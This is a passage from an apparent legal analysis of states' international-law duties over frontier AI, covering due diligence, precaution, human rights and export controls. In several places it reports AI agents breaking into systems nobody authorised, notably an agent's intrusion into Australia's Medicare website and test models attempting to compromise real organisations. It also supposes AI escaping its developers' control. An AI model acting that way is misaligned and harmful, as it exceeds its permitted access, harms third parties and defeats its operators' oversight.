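The United States once argued for this principle against a stronger power. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, which used them to attack Union merchant ships. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the US government said that due diligence should be proportionate to "the dignity and strength of the power which is to exercise it". Britain said it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. According to the Commission, the tribunal seems to have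 preferred the American definition. The tribunal also criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the standard it proposed in 1872, the United States would now owe more care over AI than any other state, and it could not excuse inaction by saying Congress had passed no suitable law.

In a 2011 advisory opinion, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that rich and poor states generally have the same responsibilities when they sponsor companies to mine the deep ocean floor, although riskier activities need more care. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, had raised the question because it feared it could not afford the costs of an accident. The chamber reasoned that if poor states had lighter responsibilities, companies from rich states could set up subsidiaries there to escape strict rules,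 creating sponsoring states "of convenience".

AI developers could relocate in the same way, so a state should not get a lighter standard for frontier development merely because it is poor. States' duties can still differ greatly. Kenya owes little supervision today because it has no frontier laboratory, but it would owe a great deal if it invited one in. The seabed chamber also accepted that some precautionary duties may depend on a state's capabilities. The United States and China therefore have greater duties because of what their companies build and how much their governments can do about it. China's status as a developing country should make very little difference.

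### Disagreement over the rule online

Governments disagree about whether states have a binding duty of due diligence over activity on the internet. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described it as an obligation. *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2024) discusses the broader claim that states owe due diligence over every kind of activity on their territory. It notes that academic initiatives have advanced this claim in debates about cyberspace and have influenced government positions.

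The United States and Britain won the oldest leading cases on this duty, but they are among the states that question how widely it applies. In a 2021 submission to the UN, the United States said it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to establish a general duty of due diligence. Britain took a similar view of cyberspace that year. It said that states had agreed only to a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, and that this suggested no binding rule yet existed.

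A broad duty could be impractical, because it could make the United States answerable whenever a criminal rented an American server to attack a hospital in Spain, and no government can watch every server. This objection is much weaker for frontier AI, because only a few companies develop it and the government knows who they are. Since Canada had to supervise a smelter, it would be odd if the United States had no duty to supervise an AI laboratory.

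A second dispute is about sovereignty, the right of a state to control what happens on its territory. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three positions. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised intrusion by one state into another's networks is unlawful. Japan and most Western states consider an intrusion unlawful only if it has some effect, such as physical damage, lost functionality or interference with a government function. Britain does not accept that international law yet contains a separate rule of sovereignty that a cyber operation can break. The United States has avoided committing itself, saying only that such operations may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

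Kurosaki attributes the British and American positions to the two countries' interest in spying on foreign networks. Those positions now weaken their legal complaint if another state steals the weights of an American or British model. China asserts sovereignty much more strongly, although its critics accuse it of many intrusions. In 2015 Xi Jinping said that governments must not carry out cyber activities that harm another country's security, or even "connive at" them. Conniving at such activities is close to what the court condemned in *Corfu Channel*, so China would find it awkward to reject due diligence outright.

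### The Medicare breach

In law, attribution means treating an act as the act of a state and not only of a private party. A company's conduct normally becomes the state's only if the company was exercising governmental authority, if the state directed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopted it as its own. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics website in June 2026 seems to meet none of these conditions, so it would not count as an act of the United States. The Lowy Institute noted that there was no suggestion that Washington had ordered it.

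A state is still responsible for its own failures of supervision. Foster quotes the International Court of Justice as saying that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the measures needed to limit private companies' emissions. Similarly, Australia could claim that the United States had failed to regulate OpenAI, without claiming that OpenAI had acted on behalf of the United States.

An AI agent's actions would be easier to attribute to a state if the government ran the agent itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, was operating the American models that tried to compromise real people and organisations during its tests. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, points out that a state is responsible for what its own bodies do, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. It is less clear that a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident.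 Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses this in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, an October 2026 post on EJIL: Talk! that lists the Australian breach among the year's incidents. She imagines a state using AI to defend itself, and the AI attacking another state's systems without its operators' knowledge. Whether that is unlawful depends partly on whether breaching the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent. Van Benthem assumes that such a duty exists, which Britain would dispute.

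The harm to Australia was probably too small for the no-harm rule. The agent gained high-level access that let it write files to the server, according to Stone, but investigators found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Australia lost some staff time and the use of a website. Those losses are detectable, and perhaps slightly more than that, but courts would have difficulty calling them significant. Australia would have a stronger complaint about the activity that led to the breach. OpenAI was running a capable agent with internet access and without its usual safeguards, and another run could have damaged a hospital or a bank. If that activity carried a risk of significant harm, the US government had a duty to supervise it even though this breach did little damage.

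Whether the harm was foreseeable is harder to decide. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* warns that AI agents may escape international accountability, because states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm and agents can act unpredictably. No official in Washington could have predicted that an agent researching medical spending would break into this particular website. If the law required that kind of prediction, governments would be less responsible for AI agents that were poorly understood than for those that were well understood.

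The law probably requires less specific foresight, such as foreseeing that AI will harm somebody without knowing whom. The Commission asks whether a "properly informed observer" knew or should have known of the risk, even if the people in charge did not. Marques, writing about AI that states deploy themselves, argues that harm is foreseeable if it results from known weaknesses and poor testing, whether or not anyone intended it. Coco and Dias likewise argue that a state should know AI may fail in situations outside its training.

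By June 2026 the US government had good reason to expect some kind of intrusion. Anthropic had described an AI-run hacking campaign the previous November, and the executive order of 2 June set up a secret benchmark of how well models can hack. But most of the evidence that agents would break into foreign systems without instructions came out later that summer. The United States therefore has a reasonable defence for the first breach, but it would have a much weaker one for a repeat in 2027, because due diligence is a continuing duty. The Commission gives the example of a reservoir that was safe until an earthquake made it dangerous, and which the state must from then on treat as a hazard.

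The US government could have asked Congress to require AI companies to test hacking-capable agents without internet access, check their logs promptly and report any intrusion, none of which needed new science. Instead, the June order relied on voluntary testing, whereas the 2001 articles require a government to authorise hazardous activities in advance. State laws did not fill the gap. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, notes that California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents", which leaves out many dangerous break-ins. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose several of its agents' earlier intrusions.

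The lack of a duty to report intrusions may be the most serious failure, because a government cannot warn the victim of an intrusion it has not heard about. It is unclear when the US government learned of the Medicare breach. If it knew before Australia did and kept quiet, the comparison with *Corfu Channel* would be strong. If it did not know, Australia would have to argue that a careful government would have made sure it knew.

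Australia would probably lose a claim that the United States had breached the no-harm rule. The harm was slight, the type of accident was fairly new, and the United States denies that due diligence binds it online. Australia would have a stronger claim that the US government neglected its duty to supervise a hazardous activity, but only if testing AI agents counts as hazardous. To establish US responsibility, Australia would not need to prove that better rules would have stopped the agent. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the climate opinion requires proof of causation only for reparation.

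### The development of superintelligence

The conduct of the private companies building the most advanced American AI systems would not currently be attributed to the United States, because the government does not direct their work. That would change if the government took over a laboratory or gave a company detailed orders, as it might in a race with China. A state that runs a superintelligence project itself would be directly responsible for what the project did. If the work stays private, the state is still responsible for supervising the companies.

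It may be unclear which state must supervise when, for example, a Californian company trains a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Under the 2001 articles, territorial jurisdiction generally takes priority over other kinds, but states with concurrent jurisdiction must each comply, and do so jointly where appropriate. The United States could not escape its duty just by letting its companies build abroad, though the host state would also have one.

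The risk is large enough to count as significant. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and many experts think the chance is far higher. Deaths from an engineered disease or a failed power grid would be physical harm by any definition. The state of origin could still argue that the deaths did not result from a physical quality of AI development, but this is a poor reason to exempt its companies' most dangerous activity.

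Foreseeability is the main dispute. The heads of leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe, and the UN's scientific panel has described how its preconditions came together in 2026. A government that has heard these warnings cannot plausibly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. It can still argue that the danger is too speculative to count as a real risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies. Under the 2001 articles, a state may have to take precautions before the science is complete, but the articles exclude activities with only a very low probability of significant harm. A state that put the chance of disaster near zero would therefore deny owing any duty.

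If the articles did apply, the United States would have to license frontier training runs that might produce a superintelligence, assess the danger to other countries and notify nearly every government in the world. It would then have to wait up to six months for their answers. Some estimates put the American lead over China at about six months, so US officials would probably resist waiting unless China did too. The United States could withhold technical details under security exceptions, and no other state could veto the project. Still, it would have to put its estimate of the danger in writing, and other governments could challenge that estimate.

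Neither leading state requires developers to get permission before training a frontier model, so on a strict reading of the articles, both may already be falling short. A more cautious lawyer would reply that the articles are not a treaty and were not written with software in mind, and that no court has held that training an AI model is a hazardous activity.

Coco and Dias think a state breaches the no-harm rule only if harm occurs and the state fails to compensate the victim. If they are right, the rule is almost useless against human extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim. But a state can breach its procedural duties before any harm occurs. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had done so, although Argentina had not proved the pollution it alleged. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess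 a road beside the San Juan River, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The best present claim against a state leading in AI is therefore that it has not properly assessed the danger or consulted the countries at risk.

### What an injured state could do

Protest is the easiest response. Australia could formally object, demand an explanation and ask the United States to consult on preventing another breach. It can do this without anyone's permission and before any serious harm has happened. Protests also help shape customary law, because a government that objects to a foreign AI intrusion as unlawful adds to the practice that the United States says is missing. But the state receiving a protest may ignore it, and an ally that relies on American protection may hesitate to press its complaint hard.

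Australia could also take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as retorsion, such as refusing to buy OpenAI's products. It would not have to prove that anyone had broken international law. This may be the most useful response for a country with a large market, since it directly affects the company that can fix the problem, but it would be of little use to a country with a small market, such as Nauru.

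A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a commitment in a trade treaty, but becomes lawful as a proportionate response to another state's breach. As Kurosaki stresses, the breach must come first. If Australia suspended a treaty commitment and a tribunal later found that the United States had taken enough care, Australia itself would have broken the law. Countermeasures also cannot include force, and a powerful target could retaliate and do the injured state much greater harm.

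Self-help is risky even for a victim with a good case. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. The court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, Australia probably could not hack into OpenAI's servers to learn what the agent had done. A state may sometimes plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki calls this plea narrow and contested. A runaway superintelligence might qualify, but few states could shut down a data centre in Texas, and bombing it would raise the separate issue of the prohibition on force.

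Courts can settle the facts and the law only if they have jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented, in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Other countries therefore cannot sue either leading state there without its agreement, unless a relevant treaty gives the court jurisdiction. *Trail Smelter* went ahead only because Canada agreed to arbitrate. A state that wins may also wait a long time for payment. Albania did not settle the *Corfu Channel* damages until the 1990s. The Security Council could in principle order a state to act, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

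The 2001 articles offer a more modest procedure that would suit AI incidents. If states cannot agree on how to settle a dispute within six months, any of them may call for an impartial fact-finding commission. Australia had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own agent, so independent investigators with access to the logs would have been valuable. But no treaty requires the United States or OpenAI to admit them.

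States that cannot sue could still seek an advisory opinion through the General Assembly. A majority there could ask the court what states owe each other over frontier AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing could veto the request. The climate opinion came about this way, after Vanuatu's government took up a campaign by law students in the Pacific. An opinion on AI would not bind anyone, though Foster expects the climate opinion to influence lawyers, governments and later lawsuits. In the climate opinion, the court also held that every state has a legal interest in the duty to protect the climate, so any state may object to a breach. If the court held the same about catastrophic AI risk, Kenya could complain about an American or Chinese project without showing special harm to itself. But the climate opinion took nearly 28 months from request to delivery, and AI developers could build several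 new generations of models in that time.

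## Precaution and the right to life

The no-harm rule is a duty that states owe to other states. Under human rights law, a government also has duties to individual people, including a duty to protect their lives. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument has four premises:

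1. There is a non-zero risk that AI will cause human extinction, which would be irreversible.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it applies to AI.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including uncertain threats and threats from private companies.
4. A state owes this duty to people abroad if the threat comes from its territory.

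If all four claims are true, a state that hosts frontier AI development must regulate it now, without waiting for proof of danger. The claim about precaution is the weakest, but the argument depends on it only partly.

### How likely the harm must be

A non-zero risk is too low a threshold for a duty to act. Nobody can show that a new vaccine or particle accelerator has no chance of causing a catastrophe, so such a duty would cover almost everything. International bodies use a higher threshold. In its 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, asks whether a threat to life is reasonably foreseeable.

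Druzin and colleagues rely mostly on expert opinion to show that the risk is real. In a 2022 survey they cite, over a third of researchers who work on language AI thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but the survey question was only whether such a catastrophe was plausible.

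Governments' own statements may matter more in law because they show what a government knew. The US government's 2023 plan for AI research listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term dangers. The same year, China's representative at an AI safety summit in Britain called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". A later US administration may disagree with that plan, but it cannot claim that nobody had raised the danger.

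Opponents reply that the danger is imaginary. In 2024 Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that a Californian safety bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction". That objection is harder to make since the break-ins of 2026, which showed that AI agents can get around restrictions and act on systems their operators never meant them to touch. This evidence is probably enough for a plausible indication of risk, though it does not show that extinction is likely.

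### The disputed status of precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Lawyers disagree about how much this demands. Applied to AI, the principle could mean any of these:

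| Version | What it would mean for AI | Legal support |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A government may restrict AI before anyone has proved it dangerous | Strong, including in trade law and EU law |
| Duty | A government must take reasonable precautions | Moderate, mostly in cases about the environment |
| Reversed burden of proof | A developer must prove its system safe before going ahead | Weak |

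Rules that permit precaution are useful to countries that import AI. If the EU restricted a dangerous American model and the United States brought a trade complaint, the EU could cite a 2001 WTO ruling on asbestos. The ruling allows governments to rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

But Druzin and colleagues need precaution to be a legal duty, and whether it is one remains unsettled. In 2006 a WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only "a trend" towards making it customary law. In 2024 the full tribunal said that states must apply precaution to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. Support is growing, but mainly in environmental law, and some scholars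 think the principle does not apply outside that field.

Druzin and colleagues reply that the principle was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns. This argument is weak, because a rule can protect people from one danger without covering every other. Their better argument is that treaties also use precaution for chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. However, the WTO's food safety agreement allows but does not require governments to take provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient.

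The case for reversing the burden of proof is even weaker. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice did not accept that a precautionary approach reverses the burden under the river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. Druzin and colleagues accept that a reversal lacks enough international support, though they find it logical for AI because developers hold most of the information about their systems.

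### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Approving a new drug risks side effects and banning it risks deaths from the disease, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both. Similarly, building superintelligence risks losing control of it, while a halt might delay cures or let a more reckless rival take the lead.

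As Druzin and colleagues point out, Sunstein still accepts precaution, with a large margin of safety, against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It is a good reply when only one option could be catastrophic. Humanity could recover from a delay in curing cancer, terrible as that would be, but not from extinction.

The reply fails if every option could be catastrophic. A US government that expected China to build a dangerous system during an American halt would have to compare that danger with the danger of continuing American development, and it could not determine from precaution alone which was worse. It would also have to consider options that might reduce both dangers, such as an agreement with China.

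Other critics say that AI's benefits outweigh its speculative risks. The law professor John McGinnis wrote in 2022 that governments should postpone regulating existential risk until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that Principle 15 requires only that measures be cost-effective, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given goal, and not that their benefits exceed their costs. Their reading is correct, but it does not settle how much safety to aim for. If the goal is zero risk, the cheapest way to reach it might be a total ban.

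Supporters of regulation can also use cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to five million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction for the eight billion people alive by more than 5 million/8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction could easily believe that a year of safety research would achieve this, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million could not. These critics and supporters therefore disagree mainly about how large the risk is and whether delay would reduce it.

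McGinnis's advice to wait is reasonable if the danger will become obvious while there is still time to act. Druzin and colleagues doubt that it will, and quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Governments that wait still have reason to test AI systems and collect incident reports, since that is how they would learn more.

### The duty to protect life

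The right to life forbids state agents from killing people arbitrarily. This prohibition covers AI that a government builds or uses, but private companies build most frontier AI, and human rights treaties do not bind them directly. Under the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles create no legal obligation. States, however, must also protect people from threats that others create, so a government cannot defend itself by saying that a private company built the system.

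Cases about dangerous activities are the best support for this duty. In 1993, two years after an expert report warned the authorities, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in the slum beside it. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. Under the court's case law, states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. The duty applies even if precaution is not a general principle of law.

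But people already understood that methane can explode. When police fail to protect a particular person from an attacker, the European Court asks whether they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk. The risk from superintelligence would probably not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues argue for a broader test when a threat faces all of society. They rely on the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36, which covers foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies. The comment also endorses precaution, but only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. General comments are influential but do not bind states.

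*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), one of the cases they cite, supports their argument less than they suggest. People from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that Australia had done too little to protect them from climate change. The committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, so a threat need not be imminent. However, it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It found violations only of their rights to culture and to private life, family and home.

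A leading state could make the same argument about superintelligence. It would be persuasive if superintelligence were 15 years away and the government were using the time to prepare. It would be much less persuasive if companies might build it within a few years, because a government that lost control might not get a second chance.

### Victims in other countries

Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's "jurisdiction". Someone in Nairobi would have a claim against the United States over an AI system in California only if "jurisdiction" includes people abroad who are endangered by American activities. Human rights bodies disagree about whether it does.

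In 2017, answering questions from Colombia about protecting the Caribbean Sea, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that victims of cross-border environmental damage fall under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage began if an activity there caused the violation of their rights. According to ASIL's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*, the court looked at whether the state controls the activity, because a state with that control can prevent the harm. *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* calls this a first for a human rights court but criticizes the court for leaving the limits of the new test unclear.

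The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child followed this approach in *Sacchi* (2021). Sixteen children had complained about the emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee accepted that a state can owe duties to children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions and could reasonably have foreseen the harm. But it dismissed the complaint because the children had not first gone to national courts.

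The European Court of Human Rights refused to go this far in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people living in Portugal had brought a complaint about climate change against Portugal and other states. The court accepted that the foreign states controlled emissions on their territory, that the emissions contributed to harm abroad, and that climate change was "truly existential" for humanity. It still found that these states had no jurisdiction over the applicants, because a state must control the victim, not just the source of the harm.

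Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) notes that the judges drew on an earlier case about visa applications at Belgian embassies. The court had held there that a government does not gain jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its decisions affect them. The judges also worried that the victims of climate change could be anywhere. They denied that their ruling left a gap, since each state still had duties to its own residents. Rocha, writing on Verfassungsblog, calls the outcome "an odd result", because a state can be responsible for harmful conduct under general international law yet have no jurisdiction under the European Convention.

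If an AI system from a London laboratory disabled a hospital in Lisbon, the patients could argue under the Inter-American approach that they were within Britain's jurisdiction. That argument would probably fail in the European Court, although *Duarte Agostinho* dealt only with climate change and left open more localised environmental harm. A claim about superintelligence would be even closer to the climate case, because nearly everyone on Earth could bring it. The harm might be easier to trace to one country than global warming is, but the court refused jurisdiction in the climate case even though it accepted some causal link.

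Neither regional court has authority over the United States or China. The United States has ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights, but has long maintained that the treaty applies only within its territory. China has signed the treaty without ratifying it. Neither country lets individuals bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee or the Committee on the Rights of the Child. The Inter-American Commission can hear petitions against the United States, but the US government treats its recommendations as non-binding.

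This weakens one of Druzin and colleagues' main reasons for using human rights law, which is that human rights tribunals already have jurisdiction to hear complaints. They do for Britain and France, but hardly for the two leading states. Druzin and colleagues also say that the right to life is customary law and so binds every state, but custom may not include the broad duties that these courts and committees have read into their treaties.

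A state's duties to people abroad matter less when the risk is human extinction. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill Americans in America, whom the US government must protect on any reading of the law, and most precautions that protected them would also protect people abroad. On the day it decided *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court held in another case that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. People living in Britain might bring a similar case over an AI laboratory in London.

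Duties to people abroad would still matter for harm that falls mainly on other countries, such as an attack on a foreign hospital. They could also require a government to count foreigners' losses when it decides how much risk is acceptable.

### What a leading state would have to do

Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form regulation should take, but the cases on dangerous activities suggest some requirements. The clearest is licensing, which neither leading state requires for frontier training. The duty to assess risks would also require serious testing, which the voluntary American scheme does not guarantee.

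Druzin and colleagues want governments to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the dangers. Nobody fully understands existing models, so this rule would block even fairly harmless ones. It also would not stop a superintelligence from escaping before its developer tried to sell it. A better rule would cover training and internal use, and require developers to show that the risk is below a stated limit.

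A court would rarely order a complete halt, because human rights law usually lets governments choose how to protect people. The duty would require a halt only if no lesser measure could make the risk acceptable. Druzin and colleagues come close to this view when they write that if developers cannot design AI to respect the right to life, states must consider whether AI programmes are compatible with that right.

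If an AI accident killed people without ending humanity, the government would also have to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues argue that developers who go ahead knowing they cannot predict a system's effects should bear more responsibility. Precaution may require governments to share information. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant, citing "prudence and caution". By analogy, the United States and China should tell other countries about serious losses of control over AI systems.

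Every state that accepts the right to life has the same formal duty to protect it, but as with the no-harm rule, the duty is much heavier in practice for states with frontier developers to supervise. Under Principle 15, states should also apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so the United States and China should do more.

A leading state may argue that caution is pointless if its rival does not slow down. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state's duty to act on climate change does not depend on what any other state does. This reasoning fits AI less well, because a slowdown at the wrong time could let a more reckless rival catch up. Since the duty is to protect lives, the US government could defend a faster pace if it had good evidence that slowing down would put more people at risk. It would find it much harder to defend not requiring incident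 reports, because such a requirement would hardly slow anyone down.

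## Controls on chips, models and know-how

The no-harm rule and human rights law mainly give a leading state reasons to supervise its own companies. It can also try to stop dangerous AI from spreading to other countries. Acting alone, it can restrict who buys advanced chips, who rents powerful computers and who may use or copy its companies' models. The United States and China both moved to tighten such controls in 2026.

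### Chips and rented computers

A developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. Few companies can make these chips, and they have to be physically shipped, so a government can control them more easily than a computer file. Under US export controls, a seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips to certain countries or buyers. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to chips made abroad with American technology, including those from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

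BIS has expanded these controls unevenly since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed them for exports to China of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS began to judge each licence application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. Exporters had to meet strict conditions, including testing in the United States and checks on the customer. In May BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (CM Trade Law, 2026).

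A Chinese company could still rent American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing such computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

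"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a plausible amount for a frontier model, if they ran at 40% of their rated speed with 16-bit numbers. The rule therefore covers projects far smaller than frontier training. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot easily avoid the rule by spreading the work across several sites.

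### Weights, secrets and distillation

Chip controls achieve much less if a rival can steal the finished model. A developer can protect its weights by keeping few copies, giving few people access to them and limiting how fast data can leave the building. A cap of one megabyte per second on outgoing data would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about two hours to almost 12 days. The cap would still let out over 300 pages of text every second, so ordinary customers might hardly notice it. Nevo and colleagues at RAND describe five levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states.

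The US government has done less to control weights than chips. In January 2025 it introduced export controls on the unpublished weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule containing these controls, and the November 2026 rule repealed them. The government could have made good security a condition of a licence to store weights abroad, although export controls would not by themselves have stopped theft.

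Employees can also take know-how with them. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, secretly worked with two companies based in China, including Shanghai Zhisuan, which Ding had founded. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and imposed a 12-month sentence, and the Justice Department is appealing. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, an investor in it and three related companies. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious".

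Guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a rival sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes teams that shared premium subscriptions and sent millions of requests through intermediaries to hide where they came from. It alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

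Some of the advisory's dates are impossible. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The mistake is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but it does not refute the wider accusation.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and said the United States wanted to keep a monopoly on computing power and data and to stop other countries from sharing in AI's benefits. The US agencies agree that distillation is generally legitimate, but they object to companies that disguise their identity and break the terms of use. The ministry denied that charge only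 in general terms.

The agencies advise developers to look for unusual traffic, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could hurt innocent users. For example, a clinic in Nairobi that uses an American model through a reseller might look suspicious and receive slightly worse answers without knowing it.

### Restrictions on finished models

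On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two finished models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep them from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" (Froman, *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*), including its own foreign employees. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

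The letter was separate from the executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary testing scheme. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made that scheme mandatory without a statute. The government based the letter on export control law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that export laws were not designed for this purpose. It calls the decision arbitrary because the government apparently acted on an outside report of a way around the models' safeguards, not on formal tests against agreed limits. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks later OpenAI, under government pressure, confirmed that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted.

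Cody thinks the June controls could not last while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Governments have also had much less success controlling exports of software and data than of physical goods, according to Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026). Still, Anthropic added safeguards because of the letter, and these may have protected people in every country where the models later became available.

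Published weights are harder to restrict. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to run a model are one plausible example. American law might also limit a licensing system for publishing weights, since *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) points out that the White House's AI framework leaves out open models, so the framework does nothing about Kimi K3.

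China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of some AI technologies, including AI that writes malicious code and models trained on the country's most sensitive data. According to Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), it would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. The draft would also restrict some agent technology, such as systems that can reliably coordinate 60 or more agents.

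The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology underlying a Chinese model or installed an unpublished model abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would exempt anything already public, including the published versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, though both exceed two trillion parameters. They would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is about as large but closed. Exempting published models while controlling closed ones is backwards for safety, because publication is the only form of export that nobody can reverse.

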